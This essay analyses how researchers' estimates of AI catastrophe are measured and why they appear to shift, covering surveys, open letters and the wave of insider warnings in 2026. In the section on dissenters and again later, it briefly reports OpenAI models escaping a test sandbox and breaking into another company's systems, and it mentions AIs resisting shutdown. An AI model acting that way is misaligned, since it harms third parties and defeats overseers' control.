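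Only 61 of the 719 computer scientists on the Institute's list (about 8%) completed at least one survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI catastrophe, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and their main results hardly changed. But those results concerned AI's progress and adoption. Ties to effective altruism could easily matter more for answers about extinction, and the first three waves included no question about it.

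The number of experts on the panel who completed a survey also fell, by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third.

### What moved in nine months

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated one of its first-wave questions for the first time. Panellists forecast where AI would stand in 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of how much a technology changes society, dividing 100% probability among the levels. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

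The Forecasting Research Institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Matching the answers also revealed larger individual changes that two separate samples would have missed. About 40 participants (15%) went up by more than one level, and about 29 (11%) went down by more than one.

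The scale measures how large AI's impact will be, not whether it will be good or bad. The panel had come to expect a larger impact, but that doesn't show that they had become more afraid of AI. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### A 62% chance of what?

LEAP turned to catastrophe in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

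This event is far less severe than extinction. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, and a computer failure that cost $100 billion would count even if nobody died. Panellists most often expected the event to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

The panel also forecast a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. So for 2050, the median drops from 62% to 2% when the threshold rises from 50 deaths (or the equivalent damage) to roughly 800 million.

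The 2100 figure matches ESPAI's 5% by coincidence, because the two surveys asked about different outcomes. The LEAP disaster requires mass death but would leave most of humanity alive, whereas ESPAI's extinction questions also cover a permanent loss of human power in which everyone survives.

Experts gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant. In the other, it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares these estimates with the results of a tournament the Institute held in 2022.

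| Median chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

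The Institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress. That fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times higher.

These conditional estimates bear on whether AI becomes more dangerous if it arrives sooner, a question ESPAI left out. LEAP's experts evidently think it does. In their written reasoning, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. An expert with the median views who switched from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress would raise their estimate for 2100 from 2% to 10%, without changing their mind about how dangerous either scenario would be.

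LEAP's first wave asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely they thought that scenario was. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give them a 55% chance of winning. The Institute corrected the wording.

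The next wave asked instead about benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The ninth wave closed three months before the warnings of September 2026, so its questions would be worth repeating. Comparing the same experts' answers from before and after the warnings could show how many became more worried and how many became less worried, but not whether the warnings were the reason.

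### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, ending about a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They discussed AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

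The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. The Institute concluded in its 2023 report that few participants, even among the most active, had changed their minds, despite prizes for persuading others.

One side may have had better judgement, but the participants' record so far doesn't show which. Experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Skill at predicting the next three years may also be a poor guide to skill at predicting the next eighty.

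The tournament's experts were not a sample of machine learning researchers. Only about 30 of them gave estimates of AI risk, and the Institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. The experts were also willing to spend months debating human extinction, which most researchers presumably aren't. Even this group's extinction estimate was lower than ESPAI's 5%, though the tournament defined the outcome more strictly and set a date by which it had to happen.

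The table is not good evidence that experts changed their minds after 2022, because the two groups it compares contain different people. The 2022 group was a few specialists in AI risk, while the 2026 group was a broad panel that included economists and policy researchers. The median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in the first group and 5% in the second, which alone would suggest that experts had become much calmer. But the figure for 2030 barely fell, from 0.35% to 0.3%, although the time remaining had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half, so the implied risk per year was about 50% higher in 2026.

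### An evening at Harvard

People can change their estimates quickly in some settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports a survey of people who attended a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

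About 180 people attended the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matches the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose one answer band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the shift look larger than it was, since 54 people stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

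The people who knew least about the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard "a great deal", the average rose by 3 points. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. All of these groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger increase wasn't just a result of starting lower.

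The respondents included 23 people with scientific jobs outside academia, 13 retired people and only eight academics, who could have come from any field. Machine learning researchers have probably heard more of the arguments than most of the audience, which suggests a similar talk would affect them less. But ten self-described experts are far too few to confirm this, and they may not have been experts in machine learning.

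Some of the increase may also have been temporary or have reflected politeness towards the speaker. The second survey took place immediately after the event, and no comparison group heard a different talk, whereas Field's small experiment with written arguments did have a comparison group. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete the second about an hour later, a larger share than LEAP lost between its first two monthly waves. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave without answering, the true change was smaller than the surveys showed.

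### Votes by societies and audiences

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The report included a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms exist.

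Neither result measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone could doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough and still fear whatever comes next. The 70% can be consistent with the majority for slowing or stopping frontier development that Sandle reported in November 2026, because a researcher might welcome a slower pace and still reject a complete halt with such a demanding condition for ending it. The difference between those two figures therefore doesn't show that opinion shifted between 2025 and 2026.

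Audience votes at debates are easier to compare over time, but they only cover one evening. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The share of the audience who agreed fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. At Harvard, where the only invited speaker warned of extinction, the audience moved the other way. Both audiences were self-selected, and neither was a sample of researchers.

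A show of hands at a machine learning conference would at least involve the right profession, but the people in the room would still have chosen the session. Suppose that 10% of those at a conference are seriously worried about AI catastrophe, and that they are five times as likely as their colleagues to attend a session on it. By the formula for non-response bias, the share of worried people in the room would be:

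(5 × 0.10) ÷ (5 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 36%

If a more famous speaker drew a wider crowd the following year, so that worried researchers were only twice as likely as others to attend, the share would drop to about 18% without anyone at the conference changing their mind. Colleagues, employers and supervisors can also see who raises a hand, so a doctoral student might hesitate to disagree with a professor sitting nearby. Someone who doesn't raise a hand could be opposed, undecided or not paying attention.

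## Public warnings by researchers, 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and July 2026, researchers joined four large public statements about advanced AI. In September 2026, one resignation led to weeks of warnings from people inside the AI companies. Signing an open letter is more public than raising a hand at a conference because the signer's name stays online, where employers and reporters can find it. People may express more or less concern in public than they would in an anonymous survey.

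### Four statements

| Statement | What signers endorsed | Who could sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone | More than 30,000 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | AI scientists and "other notable figures" | More than 350 at its launch |
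| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Anyone | More than 100,000 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171, and later more |

None of these totals is a count of machine learning researchers. The Future of Life Institute organised both statements that anyone could sign. Bengio signed both, but so did many people with no connection to AI research, and the signers of the 2025 statement included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Even if all the roughly 21,800 authors whom AI Impacts listed in 2023 had signed the 2025 statement, they would have made up at most about a fifth of its signers.

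The extinction statement comes closest to separating researchers from other signers, because its organisers listed "AI Scientists" as their own group. But that group includes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is listed among the other signers. The statement contained no request to stop building AI, so all three could sign it and continue their work.

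Only people who work at the companies building the most powerful systems could sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but many of them aren't researchers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on the day it came out, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The signers include chief scientists, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Many gave no title, or called themselves a "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean a researcher or an engineer.

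The 2026 statement is also much milder than the two before it. It warns that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and says society "may need the option to buy time", but it doesn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", whereas a colleague, Dean Ball, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary and only wanted a plan for it.

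### Why the totals don't form a trend

In order of date, the four signature totals are about 30,000, 350, 100,000 and 1,171. They differ mostly because the rules about who could sign differed, so they are not a reliable measure of how concern changed. The totals also depend on when they were counted. The 2026 statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August.

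A letter's wording also affects how many people sign it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises the 2026 text for striking the best available balance between how much it says and who will sign it. Nate Soares objected that it was "softpedaling". He pointed to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean today's hacking incidents and a signer could take to mean the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate, and thinks it was the right choice. If so, the drafters had some control over the number of signatures. Even with the same beliefs, fewer employees would surely have signed a sentence that put the chance of extinction at 10%.

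Employers also made signing easier in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, so OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their employer. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers across all the companies still stayed anonymous, though some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online rather than from their managers.

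Nobody counts the people who decline to sign, so the closest thing to a response rate is an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask divided the number of signatures on the first evening by headcounts from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because it includes signers from other parts of Google, such as the cloud business. Across the three companies, about 96% of employees had not signed. Some of them must have disagreed with the statement, and others may have found it too weak, worried about their jobs or never seen it. Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would make the list more impressive but not more representative.

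Some people also signed more than one warning. Amodei and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. Adding up warnings by year counts each of them as concerned twice, whether or not they became more concerned in between.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

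Other researchers began to agree within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one manager's impression, and in the 2023 ESPAI highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. Both can be true, since senior employees at an AI company may differ from highly cited researchers.

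More followed over the next three weeks. Liu (2026) reports in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* ("Warning of runaway AI while still training it") that Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, both for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Palisade Research, another non-profit, published video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high".

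Their estimates were for different events over different periods. The table also includes figures from The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |
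| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | Not given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | Not given | 10% is reasonable |
| Josh Engels | Loss of control of AI | Not given | Over 20% |
| Dario Amodei (in 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% |
| Paul Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Jacob Coxon | The end of humanity, if AI doesn't slow down soon | Near term | "A strong chance" |
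| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Human extinction | Not given | Doesn't know |

Hubinger is considerably more worried than the median respondent to the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Nolan calls Hubinger's figure close to the survey's 10% median for loss of control, but the survey question had no deadline.

Few of these statements report a change of mind. Liu writes that Engels had long put the risk above 20%, but that recent events had deepened his worry. Hinton's 10% was at the bottom of the 10% to 20% range he had given before. Most of the speakers work on AI safety, and people in that field gave high estimates long before September 2026. Coxon, Hubinger, Wolfe, Nanda and Engels had already taken a public position that summer, since all five appear on the July list.

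There are exceptions. Christiano had long believed in the danger, but Chivers reports that he "now" saw a risk of losing control very soon, so his view of the timing, at least, had changed. The clearest case is Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a post in which he said he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and added that he wasn't sure. He wrote it a few hours before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it.

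### The people who disagreed

Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". More useful objections came from people who agreed that something had gone wrong that summer but disputed what it meant. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like this one had helped push him to speak out. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits describes them as "generally" security incidents and suggests that better security practice may be a more achievable starting point.

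Dinaburg declined to predict the future and said that alignment looked much harder than his own work, so his view is compatible with Hubinger's 10%. A badly isolated test is a security failure, and it can also be a sign of what a more capable model might do. Liu makes a different objection, that many of the alarming behaviours in AI models appeared in extreme situations that researchers had deliberately set up. This is a fair objection to the laboratory tests, but it applies less well to the attack on Hugging Face, a real company that had not agreed to take part in a test.

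Yann LeCun had for years been the best-known dissenter among senior machine learning researchers. The Decoder quotes an earlier post in which he called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, whose title presents the company's warning as a threat.

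Others suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", which makes a product seem powerful by warning that it might end the world. This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so a higher valuation would earn him nothing. It is also hard to see why a marketing department would want a senior scientist to announce that the company had no plan for controlling its future products.

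AI companies have mixed financial incentives to warn about AI, because talk of its enormous power may attract investors but talk of a slowdown may scare them off. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of what anybody at Anthropic believes.

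### How silence can break without anyone changing their mind

A researcher who is privately worried may say nothing because they think their colleagues would disapprove. Those colleagues may be just as worried and silent for the same reason, so each person mistakes the others' silence for disagreement. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

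The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how suddenly such a situation can change. Suppose ten researchers at a company all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but each will say so publicly only after enough other people have. The first needs two others to speak, the second needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs eleven, so nobody speaks. Then two famous scientists issue a warning. The first researcher joins them, which brings the total to three and prompts the second to speak, and within a few days all ten have spoken. The number of public warnings has risen from zero to twelve, although all ten researchers still put the risk at 10%.

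Small differences can also change the result a lot. If the third researcher is slightly more cautious and needs to see five speakers instead of four, the chain stops after the second researcher, with four warnings instead of twelve. So employees at two companies could hold the same views about AI but give very different numbers of public warnings.

Some evidence suggests that machine learning researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried about AI catastrophe. When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly thought only a handful of their colleagues were so worried, when many expressed such concerns in private. As an organiser of the statement, he had a reason to say this, but he was also unusually well placed to know what researchers were saying. The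 2022 NLP survey had found that researchers could badly misjudge their colleagues' opinions, though its clearest examples concerned technical questions rather than catastrophe.

Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Three years later, Hubinger and Marks gave their warnings while still employed at Anthropic, which suggests that speaking had become easier, at least at a company whose chief executive talks about catastrophe. However, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and expressed fear in private. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who took part in Palisade's video project, told Reuters that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct".

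An open statement can be a deliberate attempt to break this kind of silence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Researchers can learn from an anonymous survey that many of their colleagues are worried, but a list of names also shows them which colleagues are worried and willing to say so.

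The timing of the September posts fits researchers voicing views they already held much better than it fits researchers being newly persuaded. In the copies that Zeteo reproduces, Hubinger's reply came 83 minutes after the Coxon post it quoted. Hubinger leads a team on exactly this problem, and it is hard to believe that he formed his view of human extinction in that time. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote later the same day that Coxon's view was "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

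Some of these people had never been silent, so "release" may also be too dramatic a description. Axios points out that influential figures in AI had voiced similar estimates for years, and that millions of people found out in September. Lichtenberg's figures support this. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because it had already turned against data centres. The hundredfold difference in audience between Sharma and Coxon does not measure how worried researchers were in February and September.

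### Who gets heard, and what it costs

News coverage favours definite and frightening statements. Jason Wolfe replied to Hubinger that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but thought AI could go badly in many ways. Zeteo's copy of Wolfe's post shows 506,000 views, against 40.2 million for Hubinger's. Hubinger was more senior and answered first, which must explain some of the difference, but Wolfe also gave reporters no number to quote.

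Zeteo's article presents nine experts. A journalist could easily have found nine worried experts at any time since at least 2023, when over a thousand ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. A journalist could also have filled a similar article with people who gave that outcome almost no chance.

Employers can reward or punish speech in ways that outsiders seldom see. Some employees in Palisade's videos said that AI laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press or exceeding their authority in dealing with outside experts, and say that the way OpenAI handled the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and the dismissals were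 apparently about confidential information, not public warnings. But employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say may avoid public warnings too. If OpenAI staff issued fewer warnings in the following months, that would be only weak evidence that they had become less worried.

Pressure can also work in the other direction. At a company where senior staff say that AI may kill everyone, a junior researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand has reasons to keep quiet about it. They might seem naive or indifferent to other people's lives, and they would be contradicting the people who decide promotions. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. LeCun's example doesn't help much, because a scientist that famous risks little by offending people.

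Granovetter's chain would apply equally to these doubters and to the worried, with each person waiting for others to speak first. Lichtenberg cites research on cascades, in which people copy a view because many others have expressed it, and warns that cascades can make agreement look far larger than it is. The week after Coxon's resignation could have looked much the same whether 30% or 90% of Anthropic's researchers shared his fears. An anonymous poll of the company's staff would distinguish between these two cases.

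## Endorsements or capability gains: what caused the change

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers brought their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years but did not raise their anonymous estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Over the same period and afterwards, many more researchers began to warn about AI in public. The earlier forecasts and the public warnings may have different causes.

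The two obvious explanations, which could both be true, are the senior endorsements of 2023, such as Hinton's, and the improvement of AI itself. The first means that researchers would have expressed clearly less concern if Hinton, Bengio and the other eminent signers had kept quiet, even with ChatGPT and GPT-4 coming out on the same dates. The second means that researchers would have expressed clearly less concern if AI had stayed at its early 2022 level, even if the same people had given the same warnings.

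### How each cause could work

An endorsement can affect a colleague in at least three ways. It may introduce her to a new argument that she finds convincing, such as why an AI system with almost any goal might resist being switched off. It may lead her to defer, so that if she has no time to study the question, she might raise her estimate of the risk because Hinton raised his and she thinks he understands neural networks better than she does. Or it may make speaking safer, so that someone who was already worried now says so. The Center for AI Safety hoped for this last effect when it wrote the extinction statement of May 2023.

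A capability gain can also raise concern in several ways. It may lead people to expect HLMI sooner. It may make the danger easier to imagine, since it is easier to picture a manipulative machine after seeing one write fluent, persuasive letters than after seeing one label photographs. More capable systems can also fail in more alarming ways, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

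These routes have different consequences for the surveys.

| Route | Forecast date of HLMI | Risk if HLMI exists | Anonymous answers and public statements | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement supplies arguments | Little change | Rises | Both become more worried | Weeks or months after people hear the argument |
| Endorsement invites deference | Moves towards the endorser's date | Moves towards the endorser's estimate | Both move | Soon after the endorsement |
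| Endorsement makes speech safer | No change | No change | Only public statements become more worried | Bursts just after an endorsement |
| Capability shortens timelines | Earlier | No change, unless people think speed is dangerous | Both may become more worried | After each major new model |
| Capability makes the danger easier to imagine | Little change | Rises | Both become more worried | After people have used the new systems |
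| Capability reveals failures | Little change | Rises | Both become more worried | After publicised incidents |

The evidence from 2022 and 2023 best fits a combination of two explanations: researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, and they felt safer voicing concern. Expecting HLMI sooner would move their forecast dates earlier but could leave their answers to the value question unchanged, because that question already assumes HLMI will exist. Feeling safer speaking out would lead to more public warnings without changing answers to an anonymous survey. The other four explanations all predict that anonymous estimates of risk would rise, or at least move towards the endorsers' estimates, but the average answers to the extinction questions hardly changed.

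This is weaker support for the capability explanation than it may seem, because deference could also have brought the HLMI date forward. Much of what Hinton said in 2023 was about timing. Fortune (2023) reports that he told an interviewer machines were "very close" to being more intelligent than people. A researcher who trusted Hinton might have moved her HLMI forecast a decade earlier without learning anything from ChatGPT.

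The narrower forecasts also count slightly against the capability explanation. If researchers had updated on what they saw the new systems do, their forecasts for particular tasks should have moved substantially, but forecasts for the 32 tasks that AI Impacts included in both waves became only one year earlier on average. A general mood that "AI is coming sooner" could have shifted answers to the broad, vague question more than answers to the specific ones. However, respondents in 2023 expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move than a date in 2060.

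The extinction question with a 100-year limit would be the best test of whether shorter timelines caused the change. If researchers expect HLMI sooner, more of the dangerous period falls within the century, so their estimates should rise even if they haven't changed their minds about how dangerous HLMI is. But AI Impacts first asked this version in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

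### Why the 2022 and 2023 surveys can't separate the causes

The change in an average answer between two waves, D, can be written as:

D = aC + bE + x

Here C is the advance in capability between the waves, E is the amount of endorsement, a and b are the strengths of their effects, and x is everything else. For the general extinction question, D was about +0.5 percentage points. Even if x is zero and D is free of sampling error, one equation can't determine two effects. Both could have been close to zero, or the endorsements could have added 3.5 points while a year of using helpful, slightly clumsy chatbots subtracted 3.

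The endorsements and the capability gains both came between AI Impacts' two survey waves, so comparing the waves could not have separated their effects, even if AI Impacts had surveyed every machine learning researcher both times.

A survey in January or February 2023 would have helped show what caused the change, but later events were too close together for even a monthly survey to separate their effects. GPT-4 and the pause letter both appeared in March, and the letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

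The 2024 wave adds a second interval, and so a second equation. Suppose that capability advanced by the same amount in each interval but there was only half as much new endorsement in the second. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

D₁ − D₂ = bE ÷ 2

If the average estimate rose by 0.5 points in the first interval and by 2.5 in the second, the endorsements of 2023 would have lowered researchers' estimates by 4 points. This strange result shows how much the calculation depends on its assumptions. Nobody knows how to measure endorsement, or whether the second interval really had half as much of it as the first. The calculation also assumes that each cause acts at once, but a warning from May 2023 might take a year to affect researchers' estimates. Hinton also repeated his warnings after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, which was a new kind of endorsement.

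AI Impacts' published summary of the 2024 survey wave contains no risk estimates. The phrase "sooner than we thought" in its title is consistent with either continued progress in AI or deference to people who say that AI is coming soon.

The share of researchers who wanted more priority for AI safety rose 19 points between 2016 and 2022. This rise is more informative because it came before both supposed causes. The forecast date of HLMI hardly moved in those six years, so this kind of concern can grow a lot without shorter timelines. The rise could have come from new members of the field, growing attention to biased algorithms, earlier systems such as GPT-3, or earlier books and letters about AI risk.

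The earlier rise of 19 points in six years averaged about 3 points a year. At that rate, the share would have risen by nearly 4 points in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but Grace and colleagues found a rise of 2. Sampling error could hide a modest acceleration, and the old trend might not have continued without ChatGPT or the warnings. Still, anyone who thinks that these made researchers much keener on safety research has to explain why the share grew no faster than before.

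### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio have both described what changed their views, and both put the new systems first.

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes two turning points. One was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. The other was his realisation that neural networks share information far better than people do. Identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then combine what they learned by exchanging numbers, whereas people have to put their knowledge into sentences to share it.

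Only the joke is clearly a capability gain. The advantage of digital copies is an argument about hardware that was as true in 2016 as in 2023, though Hinton perhaps had little reason to make it until the networks had learned something worth sharing. *Time* also cites the growth of the models. At the rate they were growing then, they could have had 100 trillion connections within five years, about as many as the human brain.

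Google published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022, two months before that year's ESPAI wave opened. If those examples immediately alarmed many researchers besides Hinton, the 2022 results would already include their alarm, and a comparison with 2023 would miss it. Hinton didn't speak out until the following year. When CBS asked him in March 2023 about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* recounts. By early May he was telling Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. His private worry therefore began before his public warning, which suggests that the date of a warning is a poor guide to when its cause occurred.

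Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument that humans might lose control of superhuman AI, but it did not change his basic belief that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and it would probably work so differently from the methods of the time that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

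When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main missing piece. He thought its basic design had probably not changed and that the progress had mostly required more computing power and better training. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might supply what was still missing. For these reasons, he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the pause letter, began reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

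Bengio's case suggests that an argument and a capability gain can be enough together when neither would be alone. For about four years, Russell's book had little effect on what he did. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made its argument urgent, but they could hardly have done so if he had never encountered it. In the equation above, the effects of C and E don't simply add up, because the size of each depends on how much of the other a person has already had.

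Hinton also influenced Bengio to some extent. Bengio says a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 explained well why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. The argument is that computers calculate exactly and exchange information many orders of magnitude faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. But Bengio had already signed the pause letter in March, so the talk may have strengthened his view but can't have started the change.

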